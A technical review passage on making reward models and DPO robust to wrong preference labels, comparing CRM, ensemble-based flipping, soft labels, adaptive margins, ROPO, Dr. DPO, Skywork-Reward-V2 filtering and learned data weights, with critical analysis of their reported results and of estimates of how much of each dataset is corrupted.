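The paper's abstract highlights a gain from 64.42 to 74.36 on RewardBench with 40% flips, all of it from two of the four categories. Accuracy rose from 72.49 to 86.15 on reasoning and from 81.43 to 85.20 on ordinary chat. It fell from 71.19 to 68.87 on safety and from 44.08 to 34.92 on Chat Hard, a category of deliberately difficult pairs. With the categories weighted equally, CRM beats ordinary training by only 1.5 points, 68.8 to 67.3. For Skywork at the same noise level, the equally weighted difference is 5.3 points.

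The two overall scores for HH-RLHF are also hard to reconcile with the category scores. If both are averages over the four categories with the same weights, any weights that give ordinary training 64.42 give CRM at most 71.6. CRM's true advantage may therefore be smaller than the reported 9.94 points, though CRM scores higher by either calculation.

On three further test sets, CRM's advantage with 40% of labels flipped was between 1.3 and 4.0 points. At this noise level, the losses adapted from DPO research all scored below ordinary training on HH-RLHF and RewardBench, with conservative DPO at 57.19, robust DPO at 62.81 and ROPO at 51.27.

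### Which part of CRM does the work

Zhang and colleagues removed the parts of CRM one at a time to isolate the effect of each. They trained all the models on HH-RLHF and scored them on RewardBench.

| Method | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| One model filters its own data | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| Ordering only, one model, no filter | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
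| Exchange only, no ordering | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| CRM | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

With 40% of comparisons flipped, exchanging selections beat self-selection by 4.7 points, provided the self-selecting model trained without the ordering. It is unclear from the description of the experiment whether that model used the ordering. If it did, self-selection reduced its accuracy from 71.50 with no selection to 67.56.

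When 40% of the comparisons are flipped, a single model that sorts its data without discarding any achieves 71% of CRM's improvement over ordinary training. The second model and the filter together add 2.86 points. The scores have no measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to tell how reliable a difference of this size is. Changing η also moves the results by several points.

Two controls test whether CRM's gains come only from extra computation. When Zhang and colleagues combined the predictions of two independently trained reward models, the ensemble scored 68.79 on RewardBench, while the two models trained with CRM scored 76.42 and 77.63 separately. In the other control, a pair of 3-billion-parameter Qwen models trained with CRM scored 77.22, while a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with ordinary training scored 72.96. The pair needed 2.60 times the computation of ordinary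 training for one 3-billion-parameter model, and the larger model needed 2.33 times. The pair needed less memory than the larger model and finished slightly sooner, because rejected comparisons skip the backward pass. Developers keep only the better of the two models, so the extra computation is limited to training.

These controls make it unlikely that the gain comes from model count or computation alone. But both correspond to the results without added flips, so they do not test CRM's resistance to noise. Neither control used the ordering, and a single Llama model with the ordering scored 73.72, above both the ensemble and the larger Qwen model.

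### Do the two models make independent mistakes?

The exchange helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. CRM's two models are unlikely to do so in the main experiments, because they start from the same pretrained network and see the same flipped labels in the same batches and order. Training on each other's selections then makes them more alike. The exchange is more likely to help when flips are random, because the resulting mistakes come mostly from memorizing individual wrong labels, and the models can memorize different ones. If annotators consistently reward length or a confident tone, both models can learn that pattern early, give the wrong labels low losses, and pass them to each other.

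Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often their two models make the same mistakes, but their experiments with different pretrained models offer indirect evidence. The table gives RewardBench scores for each pair of models after training on HH-RLHF without added flips.

| | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77.63 | 78.76 | 79.24 | 81.98 |
| Qwen 3B | | 77.22 | 82.16 | 82.38 |
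| Llama 8B | | | 81.23 | 85.12 |
| Qwen 7B | | | | 86.17 |

In these runs, the quality of the partner mattered more than how different it was. Mixed pairs should do better than two copies of the same model if different mistakes are the main source of the benefit, but only two of the six mixed pairs beat two copies of their stronger member. Llama 3B and Qwen 3B together scored 78.76, about one point more than either paired with its own copy, and Qwen 3B with Llama 8B scored about one point more than two Llama 8B models. Qwen 7B did best with another Qwen 7B and lost about four points when paired with either 3B model. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, so they may share a preference for long or confident answers.

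Research on image classification has not settled how different the two networks should be. Co-teaching+ keeps them different, while JoCoR trains them to agree. When Gui and colleagues changed 40% of CIFAR-10 labels to the next class, Co-teaching+ and JoCoR ended training at 81.5% and 83.4% accuracy respectively, compared with 71.8% for the original co-teaching.

Judgments can also be made more independent by having a network assess only examples it has not trained on. INCV, also included in that comparison, sorts examples by their validation loss before co-teaching begins. It reached 85.2% in the same test. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a tenth as many images per class, it scored 38.8% with the same kind of noise, compared with 48.8% for ordinary co-teaching, perhaps because holding out data leaves too few examples per class. Holding out data prevents a label from getting a low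 loss just because the network has memorized it, but it does not protect against an error that runs through the whole dataset, since networks trained on different halves learn the same error.

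## Weighting, softening and relabelling comparisons by margin

Small-loss selection gives every comparison in a batch a weight of one or zero. A developer can also lower the weight gradually, reverse the label or replace it with a probability, or change the score difference that the loss requires. These options are most useful for comparisons that are doubtful but not clearly wrong.

### Ten reward models vote on each label

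Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, giving each the same comparisons in a different random order. For comparison i they took the margin mᵢⱼ from each model j and computed its mean and standard deviation:

μᵢ = (1/10) Σⱼ mᵢⱼ and sᵢ = √[(1/10) Σⱼ (mᵢⱼ − μᵢ)²]

The mean μ serves as the measure of preference strength. It was 9.16 for a pair in which the preferred response refuses to reveal a singer's home address and the other supplies one, and 0.0027 for a pair of almost interchangeable questions about a running routine. The mean was negative for about 25% of the training comparisons, even though all ten models had trained on those labels.

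The standard deviation is less useful for finding wrong labels, because it was largest both for the strongest preferences and for the most strongly contradicted labels. Differences in reward scale between the models may explain much of this. If one model's scores are 10% more spread out than another's, the two will differ by 0.9 on a margin of 9 and by almost nothing on a margin near zero.

To check the measure, Wang and colleagues sorted their validation comparisons by strength (μ), split them into groups of 500, and had GPT-4 label them again. GPT-4's labels matched the original labels for 16.4% of the group with the lowest strength, 54.4% of the comparisons with a strength near zero, and 95.6% of the group with the highest strength.

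If GPT-4 is right and q is the share of correct labels in a group, keeping a comparison adds an average of 2q − 1 to the number of correct labels minus incorrect ones, dropping it adds nothing, and flipping it adds 1 − 2q. In the group with the lowest margins, keeping a comparison lowers this total by 0.67 and flipping it raises the total by 0.67. For margins near zero, either choice changes the total by less than 0.1. Flipping can therefore recover information that dropping discards, but only where the evidence against the label is strong.

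Training results fit this picture. Wang and colleagues divided the training data into ten equal parts by strength and trained a new reward model on each:

- The two weakest parts produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set. Flipping their labels made the models much better.
- The next two produced models with an accuracy of about 50%.
- The remaining six produced useful models, although the strongest part was not the best one to train on alone.

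Averaging across the ten models removes the effects of data order, but all ten learn from the same labels, so adding more models to the vote would not correct a bias they share. If tired annotators usually choose the longer response even when the shorter one is better, all ten models can learn this bias and give the few correct labels on such pairs a negative strength. Flipping those labels would make every label on these pairs wrong. Like trimming, flipping also removes honest disagreement. RIME's rule is more cautious, since it reverses a label only when the model gives it a probability below one in a thousand.

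### Soft labels

A soft label gives the probability that a response is preferred instead of treating the preference as certain. The loss is the same as in conservative DPO, (1 − α)ℓ(m) + αℓ(−m), where α is the assumed probability that the label is wrong, except that α can vary between comparisons. This loss is lowest at m = log((1 − α)/α), so α sets a target for the margin. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 flips the label. At α = 0.5 the target is zero, so the loss pulls the two scores together, which dropping the comparison would not do.

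Setting α from GPT-4's disagreement rates would give target margins of −1.63 for the weakest group, 0.18 for the middle one and 3.08 for the strongest. Wang and colleagues used a simpler rule in their main experiment and smoothed the labels of all comparisons whose strength was negative. Any α below 0.5 leaves the target on the side of the original label, so mild smoothing still trains the model towards a label that the ensemble rejects and only limits how far the margin grows in that direction.

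Smoothing also improved accuracy on the strongest tenth of the data, where few labels are likely to be wrong. With ordinary labels, the training loss there fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning superficial patterns. Smoothed labels kept the training loss from approaching zero. A gain from smoothing is therefore poor evidence that a dataset contains many wrong labels.

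They also compared full training runs on three validation sets. On the original labels, ordinary training did better than flipping or smoothing, and its accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps. On GPT-4's labels, and on the subset where the two sets of labels agreed, its accuracy fluctuated, while the runs with flipped or softened labels were steadier and better overall. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on which labels one trusts, and a model that has learned the errors in its training data has an advantage on a test set with the same errors.

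### A required margin is different from a weight

The third change that Wang and colleagues made was an adaptive margin. It demands a larger difference in scores where the ensemble found a stronger preference:

−log σ(m − μ)

A misplaced closing bracket in the paper's formula puts μ outside σ, where it would be a constant with no effect on training. The text makes clear that μ belongs inside σ.

A weight w multiplies the gradient, giving w(1 − σ(m)), while a required margin μ shifts it, giving 1 − σ(m − μ). If ten labels for a pair split 7 to 3, halving the weight of all ten leaves the best margin at 0.85, because it halves the gradients from both sides. The pair then has less influence on parameters that it shares with other pairs. A required margin of 2 for labels that favour the majority's choice, and of −2 for the opposite labels, moves the best margin to 2.85, and all ten labels still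 count in full.

This also doubles the reward scale when μ comes from an ensemble that already predicts the labels well. If nine of ten labels favour A, such an ensemble gives μ = 2.20, and the new model fits a margin of 2.20 + ln 9, or 4.39. The order of the responses stays the same, but the doubling has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty.

A required margin gives only limited protection from wrong labels. For a comparison with m = −4 and μ = −4, the margin reduces the gradient's size from 0.98 to 0.50. Wang and colleagues found that adding margins to all the data improved accuracy, but a model trained with margins alone fluctuated on the GPT-4 labels much as the ordinary model did. They recommend margins for almost all preference data and use flipping or smoothing to deal with errors.

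Developers can set the required margins in several ways. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets them from the reward model's own confidence, which avoids the cost of human ratings. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adds labels that record which of two preferences is stronger. Its loss requires the stronger preference's margin to be at least as large as the weaker one's, which it treats as a fixed reference.

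Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, take the margin from the reward model's ability to generate text. They train reward models for role-play, where a language model imitates a character. Their Act-Adaptive Margin is

M = log p(preferred response) − log p(other response)

where p is the probability that the reward model's own text-generating output layer gives to each response. They subtract M from m inside the logistic function, and they add a small term that trains the model to keep generating text, so that these probabilities remain meaningful.

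Fang and colleagues describe M as the model's confidence in the label, but it also changes the best margin, which becomes M plus the log-odds of the labels. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer A, but the model gives B a log-probability 2 units higher. The best margin for A over B is then −2 + ln(6/4), or −1.59, so the reward model ranks B first. With enough labels per pair, the reward would include the log-probability of the text as a bonus. As written, M also sums over all the words of a response, which favours short responses.

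The bonus seems to have helped in their tests. The table shows the percentage of human preferences that each Qwen2.5-7B reward model reproduced, averaged over familiar and unfamiliar characters.

| Training | Consistency with the character's background | Attractiveness of the character |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry loss | 56.5 | 55.1 |
| With Act-Adaptive Margin | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| With margin and text-generation term | 68.6 | 66.4 |

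Fang and colleagues trained each model on fewer than 5,000 expert comparisons and did not flip any labels in these runs. The gain is therefore evidence that a generator's probabilities help when preference data are scarce, but it does not show resistance to corruption. The same bonus could do harm on tasks where good answers are improbable.

### Weights computed from the current margin

Two methods from DPO research weight each comparison using only its current margin, so they need no ensemble. Both carry over directly to a reward model, although the original experiments tested them on policies.

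*ROPO* replaces the logistic gradient 1 − σ(m) with

[4α/(1 + α)²] · (1 − σ(m)) · (1 + ασ(m))

Here α controls how strongly the method suppresses contradicted labels, and the first factor keeps the maximum at 1. The main experiments use α = 14. The last factor is small when the model contradicts the label, but it never falls below 1, so even at a margin of −10 the gradient is 0.25. The model can therefore still learn from a correct label that it strongly contradicts.

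Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, propose Dr. DPO, whose loss for a batch is

−β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

Its gradient is the logistic gradient with each comparison weighted by σ(m)^(1/β′) divided by the batch average of that quantity. A small β′ concentrates training on comparisons whose labels the model already predicts, and a very large β′ gives ordinary DPO. Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1.

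The "Dr." in Dr. DPO stands for "distributionally robustifying", after a family of methods that train on the worst case among datasets close to the observed one. Those methods give high-loss examples more weight, which would be harmful when labels are wrong. Dr. DPO gives them less weight because its objective uses the nearby dataset with the highest likelihood. This is the best case, although the paper calls it the worst.

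At the recommended setting, β′ = 1, the Dr. DPO loss simplifies to −log(average of σ(m)). The average sigmoid loss is 1 minus the same average, so both losses rank all models identically. Dr. DPO at this setting is therefore the sigmoid loss with a step size that varies from batch to batch. Like the sigmoid loss, it tolerates uniform flips and discards the reward scale.

The table shows the gradients for a batch of three comparisons: one strongly contradicted, one undecided and one well fitted. The last column gives the undecided comparison's share of the total gradient.

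| Loss | m = −3 | m = 0 | m = 3 | Undecided share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 33% |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 64% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 73% |

Both methods shift training from contradicted comparisons to undecided ones. ROPO doubles the gradient of an undecided comparison. Dr. DPO leaves it unchanged in this batch, but lowers it once the model predicts most labels well. If the model gives the labels an average probability of 80%, the gradient at m = 0 falls to 0.31, though the gradients of contradicted comparisons fall far more. Soft labels reduce the gradient of undecided comparisons and, at α = 0.5, remove it. An adaptive margin barely affects undecided comparisons, because their required margin is close to zero.

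Whether to give undecided pairs the extra weight depends on the stage of training. At the start, every margin is near zero, so almost all pairs are undecided. Late in training, the undecided pairs are mostly near ties and comparisons the model cannot work out. In the ensemble experiment, comparisons whose margins stayed near zero had labels little better than chance, and a new model trained on them learned almost nothing.

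### Tests of ROPO and Dr. DPO

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on HH-RLHF with up to 40% of labels flipped at random, and measured how often the policy's implicit rewards ranked test pairs correctly. With the original labels, accuracy was 63.6% for DPO and 66.2% for Dr. DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, it was 55.2% and 58.8%. Dr. DPO's lead was 2.6 points without added flips and 3.6 points with them, so most of it has some other cause, which Wu and colleagues suggest is errors in the original data. GPT-4 preferred Dr. DPO's responses to the dataset's preferred ones in 56.7% of cases after training on the original labels and in 61.7% after training with 40% flipped, an increase that is hard to interpret.

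Besides weighting comparisons, ROPO removes the 20% with the highest loss, then samples new responses to their prompts. An experiment with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback separates the effects of these three parts. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Original labels | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
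| ROPO's loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| With filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| With filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Changing only the loss lowered the score by 1.4 points on the original labels and raised it by 3.7 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. The change of loss contributed more than filtering at both noise levels, although the paper calls filtering the most effective part.

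*ROPO* also claims that its loss separates wrong labels from right ones better than the DPO loss. In one run on summaries of Reddit posts, 60% of the labels in the highest-loss fifth of the data were wrong under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO. Both losses fall steadily as the margin rises, so for any given model they rank the comparisons in the same order. The difference must therefore have come from training, with the ROPO loss producing a model that had memorized fewer wrong labels.

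### Keeping or flipping labels with a trusted reward model

All the weights above are derived from the labels they are meant to correct, so telling a wrong label from a hard comparison requires evidence beyond those labels.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public comparisons and had annotators verify a small part of them, with access to search engines, code execution and language models. They developed two reward models from about a million comparisons, some labelled by these annotators and the rest by language models that saw similar human-labelled examples. They trained the "best" model on the language models' labels, choosing the version that agreed most with the human labels, and trained the "gold" model only on verified human labels.

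These models then sorted the millions of remaining comparisons without further human work. The filter keeps a label when it matches the predictions of both reward models and otherwise sets the comparison aside. In some cases, language models serve as additional judges. Liu and colleagues also tried returning the rejected comparisons to the training set with their labels flipped.

To check the filter, they asked people to judge random samples of kept and flipped comparisons. They repeated the check using older reward models to decide which comparisons to keep or flip.

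| Models making the decision | Kept labels that people endorsed | Flips that people endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8B reward model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27B reward model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

People still rejected 14% of the labels the strongest filter kept and 8% of those it flipped. They rejected 43% of the flips made by the older 8B model. By the earlier count, each flip adds a net 0.84 correct labels on average with the strongest filter, but only 0.14 with the older 8B model. Requiring both older models to agree did not help, presumably because they make many of the same mistakes.

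In an early version of the project, Liu and colleagues measured the trained reward models' average benchmark scores over eight rounds of curation. After the last round, the original labels gave 72.2, filtering gave 79.0, and filtering plus flipping gave 83.0. When they ran the same procedure without human labels to guide the language models, filtering gave 74.2 and flipping added only 0.3. In seven of the nine measurements from that unguided run, including the one before the first round, adding flipping gave a lower score than filtering alone. Most of the differences were about half a point and may be noise, but there was no sign of the steady gain that flipping brought in the guided run.

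The human check could miss a bias shared by the people who judged the samples and the annotators whose labels trained the gold model. Both groups probably followed the same protocol, and a shared bias would raise the agreement figures. If the protocol led annotators to favour confident answers, for example, the gold model would learn this preference, flip correct labels that favour cautious answers, and still pass the check. Unlike a low weight, a wrong flip leaves a fully weighted error in the data.

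### Choosing weights by their effect on target data

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, judge a comparison by whether training on it improves the reward model on a small set of trusted comparisons, the target set, rather than by whether its label is correct. The reward model minimizes Σ wᵢ ℓ(mᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight of comparison i, and an outer procedure adjusts the weights to minimize the trained model's loss on the target set.

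The outer procedure needs the derivative of the target loss with respect to each weight. For a single training step this has a simple form:

∂(target loss)/∂wᵢ = −(learning rate) · (gradient of comparison i) · (gradient of the target loss)

When the two gradients point the same way, their product is positive and the comparison's weight rises. This method can separate a hard comparison from a flipped one with the same margin because their gradients can point in different directions. Driss and colleagues differentiate through long stretches of training, since a comparison may help only after many further steps. Versions that differentiated through only one or a few steps did considerably worse.

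They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a website where people compare language models. The target set held 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and coding, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checks. Weighting all training comparisons equally gave a loss of 0.663 on an equally large test set, barely better than the 0.693 of a model that assigns every label a probability of 50%. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. Much of this gain probably comes from finding relevant comparisons, because the Arena data cover many other subjects.

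Two other experiments by Driss and colleagues are closer to the problem of corrupted labels. In the first, they mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversaries. Equal weighting could harm the model, especially when the flagged comparisons were a large share of the data, but learned weights restored performance in almost every mixture. In the second, they added 110,000 comparisons labelled by Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 labelled by people. The mixture did no better than the human labels alone when weighted equally, but did better than either source alone with learned weights.

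An alternative is to train directly on the trusted comparisons. Driss and colleagues tested both approaches with the same number of trusted comparisons. At every budget, using 250 of them as the target and training on the rest gave the lowest test loss.

The method requires several complete training runs, but developers can reuse the result. In one version, a formula with 4,609 parameters computes each weight from numerical representations of the prompt and the two responses. Driss and colleagues trained this formula with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and it improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters, including on comparisons not used to learn the weights. A formula this simple can learn that a type of comparison is unreliable, but it is probably poor at finding isolated random flips.

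This method relies on the target set being trustworthy, whereas other methods rely on the majority of the data. The theoretical results, which are for linear regression, assume that the target labels are correct. Near a margin of zero, flipping a label reverses the comparison's gradient without changing its size, so flipping 20% of the target labels at random would shrink the average target gradient to about 60% of its length and leave its direction roughly the same. Errors that favour one kind of response would change the direction, and the outer procedure would then give more weight to every training comparison with the same bias. An attacker who could alter a few hundred target comparisons might therefore influence how more than a hundred thousand others are weighted.

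The procedure can also discard correct comparisons on topics missing from the target set. If the target set contains only science questions, for example, the procedure can reduce the weights of correct comparisons about medical privacy to zero without increasing the target loss. Skywork's filter would keep such comparisons as long as its reward models' rankings matched their labels.

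## Estimating the corruption rate and choosing how much to discard

Nearly all of these methods have a setting for the amount of corruption, which developers must choose without knowing which labels are wrong.

| Setting | What it controls | No protection at | More protection when |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε in trimming | Share of comparisons left out | 0 | Higher |
| η in CRM | Share of each batch left out | 0 | Higher |
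| κ in SelectiveRM | Share of labels matched to predictions | 1 | Lower |
| ε in cDPO and rDPO | Assumed flip rate | 0 | Higher |
| λ in R3M | Largest gradient a comparison can have | 1 | Lower |
| β′ in Dr. DPO | How fast the weight falls with the margin | Very large values | Lower |

Developers can choose the first four settings directly from an estimate of the corruption rate. The estimate is little help in choosing λ or β′, which are not proportions, so developers have to tune them by trial and error.

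Wrong labels keep most of their influence if there is too little protection, but with too much the method starts to ignore correct labels, and the effect on the rewards depends on the method. In the earlier example of ten labels with two flipped, the margin was 2.20 before the attack. Trimming one label gives a margin of 1.25, trimming two gives 1.95 and trimming three makes it infinite. cDPO instead shrinks the margin on the same ten labels, from 0.66 at ε = 0.1 to 0.32 at ε = 0.3. In Dr. DPO, a comparison with a margin of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a margin of −1 when β′ = 1, and 148 times the weight when β′ = 0.2.

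### Why labels alone may not settle the rate

Suppose 70% of a large number of labels favour response A over response B. If no labels were flipped, the true margin is ln(70/30), or 0.85. If 10% were flipped at random, the true margin is 1.10. If 20% were flipped, 83% of the labels originally favoured A and the true margin is 1.61. The implied margin grows without limit as the flip rate approaches 30%. Collecting more labels in the same way measures the 70% more precisely but does not narrow this range of possible margins.

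Low confidence in a trained reward model is also ambiguous, since it can mean that many labels are wrong or that many pairs are close. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), randomly flipping labels pushed reward models' predicted probabilities towards 50%, while accuracy held up well. But the models' confidence also differed between datasets without added flips.

Trusted labels can separate the two explanations. Careful annotators would prefer A in 70% of cases if there were no flips and in 83% if there were 20% flips. With about 50 trusted labels, these two rates would be two standard errors apart.

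Repeated ordinary labels help estimate the flip rate only when they cover many pairs, because the estimate relies on the limit that uniform flips place on agreement, even for the most obvious pairs. This method assumes that annotators make mistakes as often on obvious pairs as on the rest. They probably make fewer on obvious pairs, in which case the method underestimates the overall rate.

Comparisons that share a response provide further evidence about the corruption rate, because margins add up under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A beats B in 70% of labels and B beats a third response, C, in 70%. Without flips, the margin between A and C is 1.69, and A should beat C in 84% of labels. If 20% of labels are flipped, the true margin is 3.22, but the flips reduce A's observed share to 78%. Telling 84% from 78% takes hundreds of labels, and real preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry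 model can produce a similar discrepancy without any flips. SelectiveRM relies on a looser assumption, that similar texts deserve similar ratings. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if an adversary's errors imitate a systematic pattern.

### What the estimates for public datasets measure

Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, an open-source library, to estimate the share of wrong labels in five datasets. One of them, SHP, contains preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments.

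| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Cleanlab uses confident learning (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2021), which relies on a classifier's predictions for examples it was not trained on. For each label, it averages the probability that the classifier assigns to that label across the examples that carry it. If the average for "good" is 0.7, an example labelled "bad" counts as a probable error when the classifier assigns "good" a probability of at least 0.7. The library uses these counts to estimate how many labels of each kind are wrong, and it normally flags the labels that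 disagree most with the classifier's predictions.

A flag therefore means that a classifier disagrees with a label and is confident relative to its usual level. If a classifier has learned nothing and its probabilities all lie just above or below 50%, the thresholds are also close to 50%, and about half of the examples count as errors even if every label is right. The 47.77% for SHP is close to what such a classifier would produce.

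The format of the data may explain much of the figure for HH-RLHF. SelectiveRM scores responses one at a time, and the 321,600 examples are about twice the number of comparisons in the HH-RLHF training set (161,000), so each example is probably a single response labelled as preferred or not. An annotator may prefer a poor response because the alternative was worse. The label is then correct, but a classifier given only the poor response will often predict the opposite. The three datasets with low estimates have ratings of individual responses, so they do not have this problem.

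A low estimate is also weak evidence that the labels are clean. If the language model that rated UltraFeedback consistently overrated long answers, a classifier could learn to predict its ratings, and Cleanlab would flag little. Pan and colleagues nevertheless cite the low counts to justify treating the original labels of the first three datasets as correct in their experiments.

Other estimates for HH-RLHF are lower. The ten-model ensemble of Wang and colleagues disagreed with about 25% of the labels, though it had been trained on them. For other datasets, Zhang and colleagues reproduce a table from a 2024 paper by Gao, Alon and Metzler, with noise rates of 35.5–41.9% for SHP, 34.8% for WebGPT, 22–36% for Chatbot Arena, 21.3–27% for Reddit summaries and 15–37% for MT-Bench. The reproduced table does not define these rates, so they may measure disagreement between annotators rather than error.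 Two annotators who each make independent mistakes on 20% of pairs disagree on 32% of them. Some disagreement is also ordinary randomness that the Bradley–Terry model already covers.

Even when the reward is known, the share of labels that contradict it is not always the share that are mistakes. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels contradicted the task's programmed reward 60% of the time in one dataset for a simulated robot hand and 55% of the time in another, while random labels would contradict it 50% of the time. The annotators may have judged the clips by something the reward ignores, such as how natural the movement looked.

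### Estimating contamination during training

Hölder-DPO, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne introduced in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, estimates the corruption rate from the trained model's own predictions and needs no trusted labels. Write p for σ(m), the probability that the model gives to the observed label. The loss for one comparison is

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ)

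where γ controls how strongly the loss suppresses contradicted labels. Its gradient with respect to the margin has size

γ(1 + γ) · p^γ · (1 − p)²

which approaches zero when the model strongly contradicts the label. At the default setting, γ = 2, the values for a label and its opposite always add up to −1. Hölder-DPO is then a symmetric loss, so it tolerates uniform flips and discards the reward scale, as the sigmoid loss does.

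After training, the estimated share of clean labels is

(average of p) · (sum of p^γ) / (sum of p^(1+γ))

and the estimated corruption rate ε̂ is one minus this share. The paper's formula takes the minimum of zero and this value, which could never be positive, so it presumably means the maximum. The method then flags the fraction ε̂ of comparisons with the lowest p. If the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0, the estimate is exactly right.

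The theory assumes that the model can represent the clean preferences exactly, that fewer than half of the labels are flipped, and that flipped labels would have probabilities near zero under the correct model. Close pairs violate the last assumption. The formula also departs from the theory by including the average of p as its first factor, because without it the estimated clean share could never fall below 100%. The resulting formula gives the right answer under perfect separation, but the robustness proof does not cover it.

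The estimator cannot resolve the 70% example either. With γ = 2, the loss keeps falling as the margin in favour of A grows. The model's probabilities approach 1 for the 70% of labels that favour A and 0 for the rest, so the estimate approaches 30% whether or not any labels were flipped. The problem would remain even if the model learned the true probabilities. For unflipped Bradley–Terry labels on pairs with a true margin of 1, the formula gives a corruption rate of 14%. In effect, the method measures how many labels contradict the majority. The paper's impact statement acknowledges that the method treats minority opinions as noise and advises against doing so where those opinions matter.

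Its main controlled test avoids close pairs. GPT2-large, a small language model, learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons whose responses clearly differed in sentiment according to a separate classifier. The estimated flip rates were accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, they depended heavily on γ.

| γ | Estimated corruption rate | Flagged labels that were wrong |
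|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 23.7% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 89.0% |
| 6 | 41.2% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 43.8% | 78.6% |

With γ = 2, the method would flag about 2,200 of the 4,000 wrong labels and 170 correct ones. With γ = 6, it would flag about 3,430 wrong labels and 690 correct ones. But a developer who does not know the corruption rate has no obvious way to tell that 6 is better. On HH Golden, whose pairs are easy to tell apart, the estimates were nearly perfect with γ = 2.

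On the original HH-RLHF labels, Hölder-DPO estimated a corruption rate of about 25%. Removing the comparisons it flagged improved every DPO method in the test, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the full data. But the flagged comparisons did not necessarily have reversed labels. The researchers inspected them and found many harmful requests where both responses supplied the information, so neither was clearly the right choice.

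### Why the best share to discard can differ from the error rate

Zhang and colleagues tested four values of η, the share of each batch that CRM discards, by training on HH-RLHF. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench. The η = 0 result comes from their single model with ordered data and no filter, which is what CRM reduces to when it discards nothing.

| η | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
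|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| 0.1 | 76.22 | 77.08 | 69.76 |
| 0.2 | 77.63 | 76.19 | 73.61 |
| 0.3 | 75.33 | 77.17 | 74.36 |
| 0.4 | 76.09 | 71.52 | 69.79 |

With 40% of labels flipped, raising η from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered accuracy from 74.36 to 69.79, even though 0.4 matches the flip rate. Discarding only 10% did equally badly. Both settings scored below the model with no filter, as did η = 0.4 with 20% flips, so a poor choice of η can be worse than not filtering. The table has no repeated runs, and some neighbouring values differ by a point or two in no consistent direction, but the drops at η = 0.4 in the last two columns are considerably larger.

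The mismatch between the best η in the sweep, 0.3, and the share of wrong labels is greater if HH-RLHF already contains errors. If 25% of its original labels are wrong, reversing 40% of all labels at random brings the total to only 45%, because some flips correct existing errors.

Imperfect ranking could explain this. Discarding a comparison improves the balance of correct and incorrect labels only if its label is more likely wrong than right. If the ranking were perfect, only the wrong labels would meet this condition, so the best share to discard would equal the corruption rate. If the loss were unrelated to which labels were wrong, every comparison in a dataset with 40% flips would have a 60% chance of being correct, so the best share to discard would be zero. Real rankings fall in between. In SelectiveRM's tests, by contrast, the best κ was close to one minus the flip rate. Those tests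 used ratings with few flags before the added flips, and embeddings from an existing reward model, which probably made wrong labels easier to rank.

To estimate the corruption rate of a real dataset, Zhang and colleagues propose having human experts or a stronger language model re-annotate a random 5% of the comparisons, or about 8,000 for HH-RLHF. If the disagreement rate were 25%, a sample of that size would measure it to within about one percentage point, and 400 comparisons would measure it to within about four. The accuracy of the new labels matters more. If the new annotators are wrong on 10% of pairs, independently of the original errors, a disagreement rate of 30% implies a corruption rate of 25%. If they share the original annotators' biases, the disagreement rate will understate the corruption rate.

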